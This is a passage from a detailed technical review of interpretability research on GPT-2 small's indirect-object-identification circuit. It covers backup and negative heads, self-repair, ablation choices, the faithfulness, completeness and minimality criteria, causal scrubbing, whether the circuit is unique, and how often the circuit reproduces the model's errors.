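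It is still unclear what the backup heads detect. Most do not seem to rely on the prediction of "Mary" itself, which the name movers write along her unembedding vector. When the researchers removed that direction from the change that the ablation caused in the later heads' queries, most backup heads behaved almost the same. Something else in the name movers' output seems to inhibit them. Even the negative heads depend partly on this unidentified remainder, so it is safer to treat 39% as a figure for two heads than for copy suppression in its simplest form.

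Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, offer a speculative account of the backups. On their "iterative inference" hypothesis, an earlier component writes a signal that a name needs copying. Several heads can respond to this signal, and the first to do so also signals that the name has been copied. If that head is missing, a later one can still respond to the original signal. In support, they report that the backup heads move names on ordinary text without any ablation, and that they begin to do so on IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. As evidence against the hypothesis, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in this way, though Rushing and Nanda call that evidence anecdotal.

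### A reaction to loss or a standing response?

Words such as "backup" and "repair" suggest that the model detects a failure and reacts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does nothing of the kind. They varied the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps and measured how the contribution of each later head changed. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal output, λ = −1 is the output on the same sentence with the two names exchanged, and λ = 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither name. They fitted a straight line for each head:

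contribution = *a* + γλ

A negative slope γ means that the head contributes more as the name movers contribute less. The researchers tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, nine from the circuit plus 11.6, which Wang and colleagues did not list. Seven had fitted slopes reliably different from zero, all negative. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. Name mover 10.0 also had a small negative slope, so it partly backs up the other two name movers.

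Head 11.10 did not fit a line until the researchers also controlled 10.7, which had been absorbing much of its response. This agrees with an earlier finding by McDougall and colleagues that the two negative heads substitute for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, 11.10 has less left to suppress.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present. This is convincing for 10.7, but "opposition" describes the backup heads only loosely. A head with *a* = 0.3 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.2 normally and 0.3 at the midpoint, so it favours the right name throughout. Ahmad and colleagues' results, like the gradual increase that Gong and colleagues saw, are evidence against a switch that stays off until the name movers fail. But Ahmad and colleagues' results don't establish that the response is exactly linear, because the extra points used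 to check the lines lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would have fit about as well.

### Why a model would have such heads

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions. In training, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising a prediction from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the loss rises by about 0.69, because the alternatives have on average lost half their probability. A component that reduces the model's confidence when it is very high could therefore lower the model's average loss.

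The measurements by McDougall and colleagues fit this idea. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions more spread out and less overconfident, while most other heads do the reverse. But the head would also have this effect if it had formed for another reason. Most words are more likely to appear once they have already appeared, so early heads may learn to copy too readily and later heads may learn to correct them.

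A third possibility is that the head counteracts the model's tendency to predict the current token again, a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output. This cannot fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in the Pythia models, which have separate matrices. McDougall and colleagues present all three explanations as speculative. Choosing between them would require studying how the heads form during training.

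Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to work when parts are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They ablated one attention layer at a time on factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the favoured answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

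This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, though McGrath and colleagues go further and say it disproves the dropout hypothesis. Dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components and so acts as a "natural dropout".

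One recent result hints at an influence in the other direction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, during normal operation and on nearly every token. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked this pattern, and the researchers tentatively link its absence to dropout. However, they compared whole layers, so they could easily have missed a single opposing head such as 10.7.

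The backup heads' ability to move names in this task may be a by-product of what they do in other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues remark that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different roles can look redundant on one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup heads moving names in other kinds of text.

### Why ablation understates importance

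Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the difference between what an ablation does to the right token's logit and what it removes directly:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Using the ablation alone would underestimate the head's direct contribution as 0.2. Rushing and Nanda found such gaps on ordinary text for many late heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct effect.

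Part of it did not come from other heads or MLPs at all. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the layer norm scales up everything that remains. If *r* is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor *r* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against treating this number as precise.

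Rescaling should matter less on IOI because the logit difference is much smaller than either logit. The same 2% increase adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.56. Gong and colleagues confirmed that rescaling is not the main cause. When they held the layer norms' scaling fixed, the backup heads' measured effect still grew about 80% as much.

Self-repair also makes the backup heads hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single heads in the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from a head unrelated to the task. The real backups are not completely dormant, but the best standard score the researchers tried still ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94.1%. When the researchers instead removed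 other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what self-repair means for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head should still stand out after losing part of its measured effect. IOI is close to the worst case for that argument, because the repair is nearly complete. A search that removed the three name movers together, and kept components only if removing them clearly hurt performance, could discard the heads that normally write the answer. Freezing the later heads, as path patching does, avoids this particular error. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that when either of two parts is enough for the task, a circuit containing just one of them can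 match the full model perfectly and still be incomplete.

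## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Since GPT-2 small can still perform the task when some heads are missing, a circuit that does the task by itself may be only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit against three criteria. They illustrated these with an imaginary model that contains two identical, separate circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and combines their outputs with OR, so either circuit alone is enough to do the task.

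### The three criteria

Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference over IOI prompts when every head outside circuit *C* is mean-ablated. *M* is the full model, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit with a set of heads *K* also mean-ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, so that this gap is small:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

In the imaginary model, *C*₁ is perfectly faithful but is only half of what the model uses.

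Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. The circuit and the model should stay alike when researchers remove the same heads from both, so the "incompleteness score" should be small for *every* set *K* of heads in the circuit:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

*C*₁ fails this test when *K* is all of *C*₁, because nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has *C*₂ and performs as before. When *K* is empty, the formula is the same as the one for faithfulness, so every complete circuit is also faithful.

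The full model meets both of these criteria trivially, which is why a third is necessary. In a minimal circuit, every head *v* makes a difference in some setting. For each *v*, there must be *some* set *K* of other heads in the circuit for which this score is large:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

The set *K* accounts for redundancy. In the circuit that combines *C*₁ and *C*₂, removing one part of *C*₁ changes nothing, because *C*₂ still works. But if the researchers remove *C*₂ first, removing that part destroys the behaviour. Every part of both circuits therefore counts as necessary.

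Completeness is much harder to satisfy than minimality, because a single bad choice of *K* shows that a circuit is incomplete, whereas minimality needs only one good choice to justify including each head. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them, which can't prove that the circuit is complete.

### Results for the 26 heads

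The circuit's average logit difference fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance.

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues chose *K* in three ways. They drew ten random subsets of the circuit, removed each class of heads as a whole, and ran a greedy search ten times. At each step, the search drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added one of them to *K* to maximize the incompleteness score.

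The random subsets and whole classes all gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Removing a few well-chosen heads from both the circuit and the model can therefore make them behave very differently.

Wang and colleagues list four of the sets from the greedy search, which contain between four and seven heads. They found the sets hard to interpret because each mixes several classes of heads, and they left the interpretation for future work. Each of the four sets includes at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, so removing any of the sets damages the route that runs through the token after the first "John". GPT-2 small has other heads of both types that are not in the circuit. The full model might use those heads to compensate, which the circuit cannot do, but nobody has tested whether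 that explains the gap.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable *K* for every head. The table shows some of the results, with each change given as a percentage of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

| Head | Class | Heads removed first | Logit difference before removing the head | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
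| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1%. The score measures only the size of the change, so a head also qualifies if removing it improves performance. This is expected for head 10.7, but it also happened with name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers were removed.

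The 1% standard is lenient. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely meet it, and only once Wang and colleagues remove every other head that copies or suppresses names at the end of the sentence. They acknowledge that some heads contribute little. They didn't run the same test on heads outside the circuit, some of which might reach 1% if someone searched for a favourable setting.

The first row of the table is inconsistent with the faithfulness result. No heads have been removed from the circuit in that row, so 2.62 should be the logit difference of the whole circuit, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10. If 2.62 were correct, the circuit would recover 74% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

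### A smaller circuit with a better score

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit from 13 of the 26 heads. It has the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads.

The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, which makes it more faithful than the full circuit. This is probably because its errors cancel out. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, and leaving out heads that help with the task lowers it.

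The naive circuit did much worse on completeness. Removing the same random subset or whole class of heads from the circuit and the full model was enough to show a large gap, with the model performing far better. For instance, removing the three name movers leaves the naive circuit with no heads whose function is to copy names, while the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference.

The argument for the larger circuit therefore depends on completeness, not on the 87% figure. Even that argument is only comparative, because the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

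### How the score depends on the measurement

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test while varying the details of the method. They expressed the score as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong one.

In the original test, Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads at specific token positions, using averages over about seven ABC prompts per template. The table shows how the score changed when Miller and colleagues made different choices.

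| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate individual edges between components | Higher |
| Insert an average over ABC prompts | Insert the value from a single ABC prompt | Lower |
| Keep each head only at its specified token position | Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Use about seven ABC prompts per template | Use more ABC prompts | Higher |
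| Mix the two name orders | Use only BABA prompts | Higher than with only ABBA prompts |
| Divide the circuit's average by the model's average | Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The difference between heads and edges matters most for interpreting the circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, each head in the circuit could still read the output of every earlier head in the circuit. But they also hypothesized which heads communicate and where. Testing that requires keeping only the proposed connections and replacing what travels along all the others.

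Miller and colleagues regard the edge-level test at specific token positions as the best representation of the original hypothesis. The median score on this test was well over 100%. This is a different kind of failure from a low score, because the connections missing from the hypothesis must, on balance, *reduce* the model's preference for the right name, and a full account would have to explain them.

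Inserting values from single prompts gave consistently lower scores than inserting averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. A single ABC prompt supplies a specific set of wrong names that may affect later heads, whereas averaging over many prompts dilutes each name. This may also explain why the score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts, since an average over only seven prompts probably still contains traces of individual names.

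The last row of the table is purely a matter of arithmetic. Write *F*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ for the logit differences of the circuit and the model on prompt *i*. Wang and colleagues took the ratio of the averages:

mean(*F*ᵢ) / mean(*M*ᵢ)

The alternative is the average of the ratios:

mean(*F*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ)

Suppose that there are only two prompts:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a percentage of model |
|---|---|---|---|
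| First prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%, even though the circuit is off by one point on both prompts. The average of the ratios is 187.5%, mostly because the model had little preference on one prompt. The first method lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The second can become extremely large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, which is probably why Miller and colleagues saw a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the absolute gaps, which gives 1.0 here, would avoid both problems. On real prompts too, the circuit matches the model far better on average than on individual prompts.

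### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define what a circuit has to do, because "the ablation partly determines the task". They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x".

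One attention head in this model uses the position of each token, which it receives through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every sequence, so replacing the connection's value with one from another sequence preserves them. The model's output doesn't change, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Replacing the value with zero removes the positions and the model fails, so the circuit must include the connection. Both circuits are correct, but only the second has to compute the positions, because the replacement value in the first already contains them.

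The same reasoning applies to IOI. Under zero ablation, the circuit must predict both that a name comes next and which name it is, whereas under mean ablation over ABC prompts it only has to select the right name. Wang and colleagues set out to explain only that selection.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz found a clear example in a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other questions barely changed that preference. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model depended on them, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

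This argument explains why zero ablation and mean ablation should give different scores, but not the rest of the variation. The score also changes with the number of ABC prompts and the order of averaging, which affect the measurement but not the task. The 87% figure therefore depends on the measurement procedure and is not a fixed property of the circuit.

### Finding the least harmful replacement

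A possible remedy is to find the replacement that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model. "Deletion" removes the component's information about the input, and only this effect reflects how much the component matters. "Spoofing" adds misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or leave it with a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training.

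Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with whichever constant keeps the ablated model closest to the original on average:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(model with *a* inserted, original model)

Here *L* measures the difference between two outputs. For example, suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, the model then squares this number, and *L* is the squared error. The correct results are 1 and 9.

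| Replacement | Result after squaring | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Value from a random input | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Mean (2) | 4 | 17 |
| Best constant (√5, about 2.24) | 5 | 16 |

None of the four replacements contains any information about the current input, so they all remove the same information. Any error above 16 must therefore come from spoofing. The same holds in general, because a replacement chosen without regard to the input is a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't have a lower error than the best constant.

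Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, it did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as inserting values from random IOI prompts, and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments comes from spoofing.

They then compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits optimised by a search algorithm. Under the other types of ablation, the algorithm found circuits with fewer edges than the manual one and errors 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had an error only 29% lower, so the manual circuit looks fairly close to optimal by this measure, though far from it by the older ones.

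This is encouraging for the manual circuit, but the argument is partly circular. Li and Janson reason that the circuit probably contains the important parts, because researchers chose them with a detailed understanding of the model, and they count its good score as evidence for their method. So the score cannot also be independent evidence for the circuit. Their error measure also covers the model's whole output distribution, so it tests more than the choice between two names. Because they fit the constants to each circuit, the constants may partly make up for what a circuit lacks. They can keep later components working in their normal range, although they cannot indicate whether "Mary" or "John" is right in a given sentence.

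### Causal scrubbing

Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with a stricter method called causal scrubbing. Like the path tests of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, this method gives each path through the model its own input. Variengien gave the correct sentence to the paths in the circuit and gave all other paths a sentence from the same template with a different subject and indirect object.

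He ran two versions. In the first, he kept only the circuit's heads, with the proposed connections and positions, but let every MLP along the way work normally. This matches the original claim, which treated MLPs as black boxes. The circuit recovered 50% of the logit difference. In the second, he kept only direct connections between heads within the circuit, but still let MLPs process the inputs to some heads. The circuit then recovered 22%.

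The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first version and 64 in the second, both larger than the averages. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of 64 points gives a standard error of about 6 points, so the low average is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Variengien could not explain the spread but suspected that different names activate different structures inside the model.

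He gave two reasons why these scores are so far below 87%. First, replacing activations with values from single sentences is more destructive than replacing them with averages, as Miller and colleagues also found. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths instead of heads. In the original test, a name mover could read the correct output of an induction head even if the hypothesis included no direct connection between them, and causal scrubbing prevents this.

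After these results, Variengien thought less of the explanation than he had based on the faithfulness score, but he did not doubt its main claims. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best *small* sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, and that many other paths also matter but have no short description. The gap between his two versions fits that view, because much of the first version's performance depends on MLP processing that the circuit does not explain.

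### Statistical tests

None of the scores so far has a standard for what counts as good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) supplied some standards by turning the usual criteria into statistical tests. It treated the circuit as a set of edges and replaced the values on all other edges with values from prompts with different names.

Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit, and the IOI circuit failed all of them:

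- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the model should each outscore the other about half the time, within a margin of ten percentage points. The IOI circuit had the higher logit difference on only 24% of prompts.
- *Independence.* Once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model. For IOI, they were still related (p = 0.01).
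- *Minimality.* Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to it. Some of the IOI circuit's edges did not stand out from 10,000 such random edges.

Failing these tests counts only modestly against the circuit. Nobody had suggested that the circuit was exact, and its faithfulness score of 87% already implied that it would usually perform worse than the model. Only two circuits passed all three tests, and both belonged to models that researchers had compiled from programs. The independence test also detects whether some of the ability remains outside the circuit, but not how much.

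The minimality test is unreliable when a circuit contains redundancy. In the imaginary model with two circuits joined by OR, removing any single edge from the combined circuit would have no effect, so the test would label every edge unnecessary. Wang and colleagues added the set *K* to their criterion to avoid this mistake. Because the IOI circuit has eight backup heads, a failure on this test may reflect real redundancy as well as superfluous edges.

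Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% with little effect on faithfulness, so some of the circuit seems unnecessary for ordinary performance. After that, faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily, which they attribute partly to heads such as the negative name movers.

The circuit did better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones with 90% of the model's edges, presumably because removing 10% of the edges at random is likely to remove something the task needs. Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

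That last result is weaker evidence than it appears. Removing the IOI circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model, which meant replacing every edge's value with one from the altered prompt. This odd result disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit. The faithfulness comparison with random circuits is firmer evidence, and it rules out chance as the explanation for the circuit's score.

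### Whether the circuit is unique

More than one circuit could meet all these standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) treated this as a question of identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a valid explanation. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every possible circuit.

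Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and each circuit had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. The usual criteria therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when measurement is perfect. However, the circuits were tested only for faithfulness, meaning that they had to match the network's output when run alone. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion might exclude some of them. In the OR example, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are equally faithful, but only the circuit that combines them is complete.

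The most direct evidence for IOI itself comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used an optimisation method to find a set of edges in GPT-2 that performs the task with everything else set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt.

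Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half the observed overlap. They then found 20 such subgraphs, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One subgraph had three edges. When they excluded any one of the three, they still found another subgraph that worked well.

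They argue that this goes beyond backup heads. In their view, the model normally runs many separate mechanisms for the task side by side, and a circuit like the one Wang and colleagues found is one of many valid descriptions.

Their own results make this less clear. When they removed the first subgraph and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The rest of the model still contained all but 96 of the second subgraph's edges, so if the two were independent mechanisms like *C*₁ and *C*₂, the second should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second subgraph works only when most of the model is switched off. In the second case, the search may have found edges that *can* do the task in isolation without showing that the full model relies on them.

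Accuracy is also an easier target than the logit difference. A subgraph is counted as correct if the right name is ahead by any amount, so very different subgraphs can tie at 100%. Yavuz found something similar in three small language models when he inserted values into groups of 12 neurons to push the models toward a wrong answer on two-step questions. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. The pattern is tentative because he chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, but it suggests that some apparent alternatives exist only because the threshold is easy to cross.

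Different search methods can also find different circuits for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two automated methods to five newer models and six tasks, including IOI. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

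Li and Subramani point out that the three original criteria do not test whether a circuit is specific to its task. With the method that gave the overlap of 0.56, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Those circuits consisted largely of MLPs, which many tasks share, so the result may not carry over to a circuit of only attention heads. Still, it means that a circuit can be necessary for a task but reveal little about how the model does that task in particular.

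## Single prompts and the model's own errors

A circuit can match the model's average logit difference and still make different choices on individual prompts. Ordinary IOI prompts rarely reveal this, because GPT-2 small and the circuit both nearly always favour the right name. Prompts that the model gets wrong are a harder test. If the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, it should favour the wrong name whenever the model does.

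### Where GPT-2 small goes wrong

In the original tests, the model wrongly preferred the subject's name on 0.7% of 100,000 prompts. A forum author later ran it on every BABA prompt that the original templates and word lists allow, about 9 million sentences, and the model got 1.348% of them wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 884 errors in 100,000 prompts that mixed ABBA and BABA order, or 0.88%. The model may make more mistakes in BABA order, but differences in the word lists could also have affected the rates.

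The errors cluster on certain names. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the average logit difference in the 9 million prompts was only 0.02, so the model barely distinguished between them. When Lisa appeared with other names, the average was 1.82. The averages were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay was the indirect object alongside Lisa. Larger versions of GPT-2 made far fewer mistakes (0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large), and no names stood out.

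Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report a much lower accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts. Their criterion was stricter. They let the model continue each sentence with its most likely words and counted a success only if the first word was the IO name, so the name had to be more likely than every other word in the vocabulary, including "the" and "them", not just the subject's name.

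Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's choice of prompts also mattered. One of their eight objects was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained it, compared with 19 of the other 255. Without those 45 prompts, accuracy would have been 92.5%. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so the model may have continued with "the", which would not count as an error in the original test. They do not report how often the model preferred the right name to the subject's, so it is unclear exactly how much of the gap from 99.3% is due to the criterion and how much to the prompts.

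They also looked for internal signs of failure among the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 8. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", and its average activation was 56 times as high on failed prompts as on successful ones. But this feature does not explain the effect of the word "keys". Removing it lowered accuracy on prompts with the word from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers generated new prompts with different random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of those with "keys", but the same feature was most strongly associated with failure in only one of five runs.

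### The worst cases

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts containing three names, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the first prompt and gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the second. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

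*D* = Σₜ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *q*(*t*) is the circuit's. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the model. If the model gives a name a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is 4.6.

The mean over the million pairs was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The worst pair used the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt.

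Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The list alone is weak evidence for this, because four of the six pairs use the same prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and the other four pairs all involve a basketball. When the researchers grouped the full million pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" still did especially badly, but so did some other combinations of object and place.

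The corrupted prompts in this experiment changed the object and the place as well as the names. The researchers consider this fair because the proposed mechanism doesn't use the object or the place. When they kept both the same, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 and the maximum to 8.83, so most of the average divergence came from changing the object and place. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit that predicts "them" instead of "Tiffany" can have a high divergence even if it still favors the correct name over the other one.

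The largest divergences are also hard to reconcile with the predictions listed beside them. A divergence above 13 would normally mean that the circuit gave the model's near-certain answer a probability of less than one in 400,000. Yet in two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit and the model had the same name as their top prediction.

The pairs with matching objects and places are stronger evidence against the circuit. In the ten worst, the model predicted the right name while the circuit predicted the subject's, usually by a wide margin. All ten were in ABBA order and came from one template, in which two people "had a lot of fun" before one gave the other something. Nobody has explained why the circuit does so badly on that template.

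Sampling can miss the true worst case, so the researchers also calculated how many prompts they needed to bound a high percentile. With 1,736 independent prompts, there is a 99% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

### Reproducing the model's errors

A large divergence shows that the circuit's probabilities are wrong, but not whether the circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes in particular. Zhang and colleagues split the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, then calculated how often the circuit favoured the same name as the model in each group. They tested the 26-head circuit and circuits from three algorithms that select edges automatically (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning).

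| Circuit | Size | Correct choices reproduced, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, mean ablation | Correct choices reproduced, resample ablation | Errors reproduced, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

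Under mean ablation, the manual circuit recovered 95.6% of the model's performance, on a scale where a circuit with no components scores zero. But it gave the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. This mismatch barely affects an average over all prompts because the model makes so few errors. The circuit agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, while a rule that always chose the indirect object would have agreed on 99.1%.

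The higher error scores under resample ablation are not a clear improvement. Under this ablation, the manual circuit also favoured the wrong name on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model got right, and a circuit that makes more mistakes will reproduce some of the model's mistakes by chance.

The gap may arise because the model's preference is weak when it makes an error, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with correct prompts on which the model's preference was about equally strong. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. The manual circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct choices, compared with 14.8% of the errors.

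Another possibility is that the prompts used by the search algorithms included too few errors. All three algorithms were set up to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts it gets wrong, but it got only about 1% of their prompts wrong. When the researchers gave errors half the weight in ACDC's search, the resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement with the model on prompts the model answers correctly fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

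Results from other tasks also suggest that rarity is only part of the problem. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used in the search. A circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct choices (69.4% against 65.6%).

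### Two omitted influences

To find out what the manual circuit lacks, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to it. Each possible addition was one head at one of 25 kinds of token position, and there were 3,574 in all. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising candidates and then tested those exactly. They kept the set that recovered the most errors, with penalties for size and for losing more than half a percentage point of agreement on correct prompts. After pruning, 63 additions remained.

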